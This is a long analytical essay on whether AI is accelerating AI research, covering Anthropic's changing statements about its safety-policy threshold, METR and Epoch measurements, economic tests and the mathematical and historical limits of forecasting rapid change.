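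Other surveys give much lower figures. In METR's survey of May 2026, participants typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value, because people may also speed up unimportant work. That month, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small and its questions were crude. The reports from Anthropic's staff are reasonable evidence that AI helps them considerably more than it did in the spring, but they add little to what the test scores show about the size of the effect.

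### Anthropic's changing account

Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans stronger security and closer monitoring once AI doubles the pace of progress, so it has its own reason to measure the acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a doubling means that a year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline, and that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this. Anthropic must also think that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. It can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. A model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost would also count.

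The company's statements moved towards this threshold over 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| April | AI has not come close to doubling the pace of progress |
| August, public risk report | The speed-up is less than twofold |
| August, private risk report | The central estimate is just below twofold, but a higher figure is plausible |
| September, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | The speed-up is at least 1.5-fold |
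| 2 November, share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November, Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November, amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, judging by what it expects from future models |

The two August reports differ in an important way. The public could reasonably read "less than twofold" as 1.3 or 1.5, but according to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private report imply a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Even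 so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by mid-July.

The last two rows are consistent, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's future progress. But a decision based on expected models depends on accurate forecasts of them, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed of progress. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

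In September, Anthropic published another internal measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure may reflect their mistakes. It is also hard to tell from this share how much faster the research is going. If Claude leads the quarter of the work that people used to finish fastest, the overall speed still depends mostly on the other three quarters.

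### The public trend

The public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows much less acceleration. OpenAI's GPT-5 set the highest score in August 2025, at 150, and its GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the frontier has sped up by a factor of perhaps 1.1, which is well within the noise. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, with the best scores rising about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the speed-up at Anthropic is measured against a period that was already fast for the industry.

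METR measures progress differently, by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to an AI. The AI usually succeeds less often on tasks that took people longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record.

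Epoch AI uses the logarithm of these horizons to look for acceleration. On that scale, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and super-exponential growth gives a line that gets steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that the line would flatten again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This shift brings quick gains while reinforcement learning's share is small, but that share can't keep multiplying.

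The time horizons can't show whether this happened, because the test has too few long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and METR says that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, researchers need tasks on which it often fails. If it solves nearly all of them, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The best-known graph of AI progress is therefore of little use for the months in which METR believes AI research at Anthropic sped up most.

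### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam thinks these tests give a badly misleading picture of real work. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures showing how often its AI systems succeeded at internal research tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

From these figures, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible instructions and for faulty tools. Predicting the same task lengths from the models' scores on the capabilities index gives about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index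 to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Familiarity with the code can explain a large part of the gap. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the code, but OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. METR thought this could make as much as a tenfold difference, so a job that takes a newcomer an hour might take them six minutes. Allowing for that leaves a gap of about three- or fourfold, which could easily arise because real work is less clearly defined than the tests. A test task has a clear goal and a program that marks the answer, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week.

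Naam's claim about growth is more important. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the trend in METR's tests implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. By contrast, if horizons on real tasks were 33 times shorter but doubled every four months, they would reach today's predicted level in about 20 months.

Four months is a short record, and OpenAI changed its method between the two releases. The tasks may have changed as well. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, but researchers choose what to give an AI. When a better model arrives, they may give it harder tasks, so the success rate can stay flat even though the AI is doing more useful work. Naam's figures are the best public evidence of how reliable AI is in actual research, but they are weaker evidence that progress has slowed.

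The 80% threshold also leaves out much of what the systems can do. OpenAI said in its September post, *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

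### How both pictures can be right

An AI assistant that often fails can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives twenty one-hour tasks to AI agents, half of the tasks succeed, and checking each result takes five minutes. The researcher spends 100 minutes checking and ten hours redoing the failures, so twenty hours of work takes less than twelve. That is a speed-up of 1.7, even though the agents are far from 80% reliable on one-hour tasks. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from this kind of assistance and that little of it came from AI working alone.

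Naam and METR also measured different things. Naam estimated how long a task OpenAI's and Google's models can reliably finish, while METR estimated how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models are rising. AI can improve rapidly on checkable tasks and still perform poorly on messy ones. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and without such data nobody can tell whether Anthropic's models do better on real work.

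Another explanation for the difference between Anthropic's index and the public one is that Anthropic was catching up with other developers. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year, and a company seven points behind doubles its own pace from 14 points a year to 28. It catches up after six months. During that time, the company progresses twice as fast as before, but the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was this kind of catching up, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers fits his view.

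A company can't keep catching up once it is in front. If Anthropic keeps progressing at twice its old pace and releases the results, the public index must eventually rise faster too. It had not clearly done so by September 2026, but Anthropic's strongest models were still internal then. An industry-wide speed-up by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 fits the public evidence better than a doubling, though a doubling at Anthropic is quite plausible.

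### Mathematics first

Among the sciences, mathematics has changed most visibly. *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Google's systems have also begun to produce proofs.

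MacAskill and Moorhouse had expected mathematics to be among the fastest-moving sciences. The proof shows that AI can contribute to discovery at the highest level in at least one field. It doesn't show how much AI speeds up science, because there are few famous problems and nobody knows how many of them mathematicians would have solved without AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

Among economic measures, AI companies' revenue has grown fastest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in May 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing fast enough to multiply by eight in a year.

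Part of this apparent super-exponential growth comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates, as with Hanson's two savings accounts. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Todd points out that this effect will stop raising the growth rate once Anthropic makes up most of the total. Anthropic would then have to keep growing tenfold a year for the industry to maintain the new pace.

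In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader set of tests for whether computers are about to cause explosive growth. In his model, this happens when computers and software can easily replace other inputs, including labour. Companies should then put a growing share of their investment into computers, capital should grow faster than output, and the owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income. Most importantly, productivity should grow faster each year than the last. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing from the data of the time and concluded that a singularity was not near.

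Investment in computers now passes its test easily. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, which Tom's Hardware calculated was 77% more than the year before. But this is the weakest of the tests, because companies would also invest heavily if they were too optimistic about AI. In the past, investors built far more railways and fibre-optic cables than anyone needed at the time.

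The test of capital's share of income requires workers to lose ground across the whole economy, but the clearest effects so far are much narrower. In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement*, an update by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Productivity is the most important test, and the evidence for an acceleration is weakest there. If AI were about to transform productivity, software should be among the first industries to show it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, according to a September article from MIT Sloan. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, so most of the gain in coding was lost before it reached users.

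Company surveys show a similar gap between use and results. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed at 37%.

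Even a large gain in one industry would barely change national figures. If software makes up 3% of the economy and AI raises the industry's output by 30%, national output gets a one-time increase of 0.9%. To pass Nordhaus's productivity test, AI would have to produce similar gains in one industry after another, and those gains would have to get larger each year.

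## Why is a change of pace hard to see before it comes?

Nordhaus's tests can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. To prepare for one, people would have to notice it while growth still looked ordinary. Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even if every AI company published all its data.

### Curves that start out the same

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first grow at 10% a year. The first grows exponentially, so it keeps that rate. The second grows hyperbolically, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The third follows an S-curve towards a ceiling of 10.

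| Years | Exponential, e^(0.1*t*) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 30 | 20.1 | – | 7.6 |

After two years, the exponential, the hyperbolic curve and the S-curve are all within 3% of one another, and an index of AI ability or national output can easily be off by more than that. After five years, the hyperbolic curve is clearly ahead, but by then half the time before it becomes infinite has passed. The exponential and the S-curve differ by only 8% even after ten years.

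In practice, an observer would also have to estimate the starting growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a growth rate of 11.2% instead of 10% matches the hyperbolic curve at the start and after two years, and differs from it by at most about 0.6% in between.

METR's time horizons show the same ambiguity. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of its results, finds that four differently shaped curves fit them equally well. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, they reach 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. If the doublings gradually speed up, they reach it between July 2028 and March 2032.

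Clear evidence of acceleration wouldn't be enough to determine how growth will continue, since growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. Whether growth appears to accelerate can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. But Elo is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the odds have grown exponentially.

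The hyperbolic curve from the table gives a more extreme case. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. It completes ten tasks per mistake at the start, 12.5 after two years and 20 after five. After ten years it makes no mistakes, so the number of tasks per mistake is infinite. A steady fall in the error rate therefore produces explosive growth in the number of tasks per mistake. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this number. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR tests, but it might still be bad at learning new skills.

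### A small error can move the date by decades

Small differences in how growth speeds up can also change the date of an explosion enormously. Suppose a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows according to:

yearly increase = 0.1 × *x*^(1+ε)

The growth rate starts at 10%. If ε (epsilon) is zero, it stays there, and if ε is positive, it rises as *x* gets bigger. Ord calculates the date of infinite growth by adding up the time that each small increase takes. For this equation, the total is 10/ε years:

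| ε | Size after two years | Size after five years | Becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 100 years |
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.65 | never |

An observer would have to measure *x* to within about 1% to tell an ε of 0.1 from an ε of zero after five years. With an ε of 0.1, the growth rate would rise only from 10% to 10.7% by the time *x* had doubled.

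The date of an explosion is much harder to predict when ε is near zero. If a researcher estimates ε at 0.5, give or take 0.1, the explosion comes in 17 to 25 years. With the same margin around an estimate of 0.1, it comes anywhere from 50 years from now to never. In the model of AI research behind the earlier table of doublings, ε equals λ − β, which is zero when the returns to research are exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns at 1, so the evidence on AI research falls where it is least useful for predicting a date. Ord warns that with measures of intelligence as rough as today's, it would be extremely hard to work out what happens next when ε is anywhere near zero.

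### Ceilings that don't show in the rise

It is just as hard to tell when growth will end. Raising the ceiling of the S-curve in the first table from 10 to 100 would raise its value after ten years by only 7%, from 2.52 to 2.70.

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever a new disease spreads. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while the disease is still spreading.

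Researchers modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, where schools closed on 11 March 2020 and a lockdown followed three days later. In their model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, for example because they have essential jobs or break the rules. The model fitted the data up to 29 March well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The researchers estimated a 26% chance that the measures then in force would make cases peak at all.

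The two futures could look nearly identical for weeks. In the central estimate, 0.7% of confined people left confinement each day, so cases would have slowed but kept growing, eventually doubling about once a month. If only 0.3% had left each day, cases would have peaked after about three months. For each case on the day confinement began, the model's formula gives:

| Days since confinement began | Cases if 0.7% leave each day | Cases if 0.3% leave each day |
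|---|---|---|
| 18 | 76 | 72 |
| 60 | 870 | 415 |
| 120 | 3,600 | 430 |

Day 18 was 29 March. A difference of 6% would have been too small to detect given the errors in the case counts, although it separated an epidemic under control from one that wasn't.

Better case counts wouldn't have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated artificial data from the model, with no errors or gaps, and fitted the model to the rising part. A wide range of futures remained possible. They had chosen settings under which the epidemic would escape control, but the fit still gave a 3% chance that it was under control. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

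Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that forecasters often couldn't predict the final size of an outbreak even if they knew exactly how contagious the disease was. Early on, the outcome depends heavily on whether a few infected people happen to meet anyone.

Knowledge from outside the data can help predict a turning point more than a longer run of data can. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread the virus become scarce from May each year, so the researchers could infer that the turning point would probably come before then. For AI, we might similarly learn more about a ceiling on progress from a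 forecast of chip production than from another year of test scores.

Researchers have tried to find a turning point in AI progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. This kind of curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so if the fit was right, horizons could at most double from there. The next model released after the analysis departed from the curve, as *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. However, Ge and colleagues had presented their curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, and considered continued exponential growth plausible.

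The S-curve fitted the past data much better than METR's exponential, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counted as much for GPT-2, which could do only tasks of a few seconds, as for models that could work for hours. METR used logarithms, which give equal weight to equal percentage errors. The S-curve also had an extra adjustable number, which made it easier to fit the data closely.

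Their explanation of how growth might end is more useful than the date. They treat an AI's overall ability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. When one levels off, another can take off, so overall ability keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their model, the basic abilities of language models had begun to level off by late 2024, and training models to reason step by step kept overall ability rising. On this view, extending the trend means predicting that researchers will keep finding breakthroughs on time. Past data can show how often they have done so, but not whether there is another breakthrough to find.

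### When the old average stops applying

All the curves so far follow a fixed rule, but the rule can change. Many forecasting models assume that a quantity returns to its long-run average after a disturbance. Suppose productivity has grown by about 2% a year for decades, and a model assumes that half of any departure from 2% disappears within a year. If growth rises to 10% and stays there, the model will predict 6% for each following year, four points too low, until someone changes it.

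Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, regard location shifts, which are changes in the underlying average, as the main cause of serious failures in economic forecasting. To test this, they simulated a small economy and drastically changed nearly every number that governed it, except the averages it returned to. The results looked almost the same as before. When they changed only the averages, by a much smaller amount, the difference was obvious.

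The main real-world example comes from Britain, where a change in the law in 1984 led to current accounts that paid interest, so people held more money in them. A model of the demand for money that had worked for almost a decade now predicted that the amount of money, adjusted for inflation, would fall, just as it was rising faster than ever before. Nearly all the outcomes fell outside the model's 95% range.

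The earlier data could not have revealed the problem, because, as Clements and Hendry conclude, no test on past data can detect a failure that a later shift will cause. Someone who knew about the new law could have guessed the direction of the error, though probably not its size. People who expect AI to speed up research are in a similar position. They can point to a cause missing from the historical data but can't measure its effect in advance.

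Forecasters can recover quickly once the shift has happened. If growth jumped from 2% to 10% and stayed there, someone who predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's would be eight points too low in the first year and correct from then on. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, naive rules like this are often hard to beat. But they are less precise in normal times, because they treat every temporary disturbance as permanent. If a hiring spree had caused the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, this rule would have projected the faster pace to continue after the spree ended.

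Forecasters could also adjust their forecasts using the errors from an earlier shift. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) does this for the 2021 surge in inflation, which forecasters largely missed, by adding the errors that a simple model would have made in the late 1970s to the modern forecast. Someone must decide which past episode the present resembles, a choice the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. For inflation, there are several modern episodes to choose from, but someone who expects AI to change the growth rate of the whole economy has only the arrival of farming and of industry, which changed it by very different amounts.

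Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, note that people usually understand such breaks better afterwards than when they happen. The trend scenario can therefore have an excellent record up to the year it fails. That record is good evidence that breaks are rare, but it can't show that one isn't about to happen.

### The last human step

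Output can also jump without a sudden change in its causes. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the original work of research each year and does its share instantly. By the weak-link formula, research is 1.25 times as fast after two years, twice as fast after five and ten times as fast after nine. These speeds again follow the hyperbolic curve, even though automation advances at a steady pace.

Suppose AI takes over a tenth of research work each year and does it a hundred times as fast as people. Research is then about nine times as fast after nine years, and a hundred times as fast after the tenth. Automating the first tenth of the work speeds up research by 11%, while automating the last tenth speeds it up 11-fold. Anyone who judged automation by its first five years would badly underestimate its effect in the last two.

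A jump in the speed of research depends on AI taking over the final tasks as quickly as the earlier ones. Those tasks are probably the hardest, since companies automate what they can first. If AI instead halved the remaining human work each year, the speed of research would double each year, without a jump. I think this smoother pattern is more likely, but the evidence so far comes from tasks that AI can already do, which may be a poor guide to the rest.

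AI research might cross another threshold without any visible jump. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a number for AI research that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the productivity gain that better AI brings to later research, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and development, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

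Just above the threshold, growth is slow. If the number is 1.1, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 10% per generation. With a new generation every six months, the effect would take more than three and a half years to double, and ordinary variation between models could easily hide the growth during that time. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, if a company buys many more chips. For these reasons, Burtsev thinks you can't tell from the slope of a graph of test scores whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

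Measurements of individual companies could miss it too. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each improvement at one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, which copies some of its ideas. Each company could truthfully report that its own progress isn't self-sustaining, because 0.7 is less than 1. But each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the industry, so the industry's progress is self-sustaining.

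### Tests that run out and models that stay hidden

Observers may also have poor data about changes that have already happened. Suppose a model's error rate on a test halves every year, so its score rises from 80% to 90%, then 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink even though progress is steady. If progress then became twice as fast, the next score would be 99.4% instead of 98.75%, a difference of less than one question on a 100-question test.

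Harder tests would fix this, but someone has to make them before the models arrive. Long tasks are especially slow to prepare, because timing a person on a month's work takes a month. Meanwhile, the estimates depend more and more on how the results are analyzed. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, but affected earlier ones less. That changed the slope of the newest part of the trend, where an acceleration would first appear.

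An error that affects all models equally does much less harm. The reanalysis with four curves also estimates that METR's horizons at 80% reliability are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but each milestone arrives later than the published figures suggest.

Secrecy has a similar effect. If a company always releases its models four months after finishing them, the public sees the right trend four months late. But if the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months' worth of progress in those twelve months. If the company was progressing 1.5 times as fast as before, its released models would seem to improve at the old rate. Delays are likely to grow just as progress speeds up, because more capable models may need longer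 safety testing and are more valuable to keep for internal research. Outsiders can't correct for this when evidence is withheld, such as the material that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

Economic statistics lag even further behind. Suppose the economy's growth rate jumped from 2% to 20% a year at the end of June. Official figures usually compare a calendar year's average output with the previous year's, so they would show growth of only about 4% for that year. Statisticians would publish the figure the following year and might revise it later. Clements and Hendry say economic data are often inaccurate and late, and errors in the latest figures can look like a temporary shift. There would also be nothing to measure until the economy started using the new AI.

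### Why steady growth keeps surprising people

People are bad at predicting even simple exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people rapidly growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to estimate later values. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches about 22,000 after five more steps. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

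More data didn't help people extrapolate exponential growth either, as Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points* (1978). Later work is a little more encouraging. In *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020), Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to see the virus's early spread as linear, and that helping them avoid this mistake increased their support for restrictions.

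This bias can make people miss fast growth, but it can also make growth at a constant rate feel like acceleration. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI can do doubles every year, from one hour to two, four and eight. Someone who extends the last increase in a straight line expects 12 hours next and gets 16. The year after, they expect 24 and get 32. Progress exceeds their forecast every year, by a growing margin, although the growth rate never changes. Widespread surprise at AI progress is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

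Specialists largely avoid the problem by plotting growth on a logarithmic scale. But a straight line is easy to extend without asking what keeps it straight. The scale also makes large differences look small, so a model with twice the expected horizon may appear only slightly above the trend.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Spain's epidemic peaked around 18 April 2020, although Castro and colleagues' model gave only a 26% chance of a peak. The peak doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the model assumed that existing measures would continue, and on 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the stricter rules may have been important in stopping the spread. A forecast that the existing measures would fail would have been a good reason to tighten them.

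Forecasts about AI can make the events they predict more or less likely. Investors who expect an intelligence explosion may pay for more chips, which makes one more likely. Governments that expect one may require companies to slow down, and a company may pause its own training. Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development while warning that recursive self-improvement had begun. If progress then slows, people may conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

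Suppose the chance of an explosion within five years is 60% if nobody expects one, and each percentage point in a widely believed forecast lowers that chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 60% prompts enough caution to lower the true chance to 30%, so the forecast is wrong because people believed it. A published forecast of 40% is correct, because it lowers the chance by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. To find that number, the forecaster needs to predict how governments and companies will react, as well as understand how AI research works.

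One remedy is to make forecasts conditional, for example by giving one probability if companies continue as they are and another if they agree on a limit. Conditional forecasts are more useful to a government choosing between the two, but they are harder to check because only one of the conditions will come about.

### What better data could fix

More openness would remove some of these obstacles fairly quickly. If companies reported test scores when they finished a model instead of when they released it, growing delays before release could no longer hide an acceleration. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Those times would show whether rounds of improvement were getting shorter, as they must for the most extreme kinds of growth. Genewein and colleagues think regularly tracking AI's role in AI research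 is a relatively modest step that could greatly improve forecasts.

Measuring the feedback itself would be harder. Burtsev points out that existing tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but not how much an improvement in AI speeds up the development of its successor. A company could estimate this by giving some research teams the newest model and others an older one, then comparing their progress. Even a good experiment would measure only the current strength of the feedback.

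Other obstacles would remain because nobody can collect data on a limit that AI hasn't approached, a rule change that hasn't happened, or how governments will respond to next year's forecasts. To predict these, forecasters need theories about what drives progress, and the theories conflict.

Forecasts can still be useful over short periods. Castro and colleagues found that forecasts were reliable for a short time before the possible paths rapidly spread apart. The same is true of weather forecasts, and people have learned to plan around their probabilities. When Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spain's epidemic around its peak, the actual numbers stayed close to the most likely forecast for about two weeks. The equivalent period for AI progress could be several months or a few years, and it would shorten if progress sped up.

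## How well have forecasters foreseen rapid change?

Weather forecasters know how far ahead they can predict because they check their forecasts against the weather every day. People who forecast technology have rarely gone back to check, and many of their forecasts take decades to come due. Existing studies of these forecasts show large errors in both directions.

### The year 2000, seen from 1967

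In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to score the list. They rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant "not yet". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

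The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field.

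The economist John Kay found the same imbalance. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he writes that someone in 1966 who assumed that materials, transport and medicines would keep improving at their past pace would have expected far more progress than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean that they expected that share to come true, or only that each had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, chooses the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even bets, give or take a factor of five. Five-to-one odds equal a probability of 83%, so they must have thought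 each item on the main list was more likely than that. If so, they were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question are right 70–80% of the time.

Earlier forecasters did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, and people foresaw new technologies better than their effects. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) recounts errors in both directions. The systems that were supposed to integrate whole factories in the 1980s disappointed,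 while the internet spread much faster in the 1990s than forecasters expected.

Hit rates like these are weak evidence about forecasting skill. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, looked for a better record and concluded that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check (the actual figure was about 6.1 billion), but a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is too vague to judge. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they seldom had a baseline, such as a poll or an extended trend line, to show how hard the question had been. The contrast between fields in Kahn and Wiener's list is more informative than their overall score, because the same two people made all the forecasts and the same eight people judged them.

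### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. In 1988 and 1997, he asked two groups, 47 people in all, how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasters' scores.

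The forecasts were graded by Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and people from other fields 0.057. Someone who knew only how often change would occur, and gave that probability for every question, would have scored about 0.078. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Giving every border question the overall rate of change would have scored 0.128.

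The specialists' forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons held up well even after 25 years. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, when a country that went on to test a bomb in that time is compared with one that didn't, specialists had given the first a higher probability 97% of the time, and generalists 89%.

This is good evidence that some things can be forecast 25 years ahead. But all the changes came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes. A specialist could do well by noticing which governments were already working on a bomb. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, though the underestimate was clear only over five years. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell about two and a half times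 as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

### Too fast on AI, too slow on solar

The best-known failed forecasts about AI were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Four decades after that deadline, machines still can't. In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, which took nearly four times as long as they had predicted.

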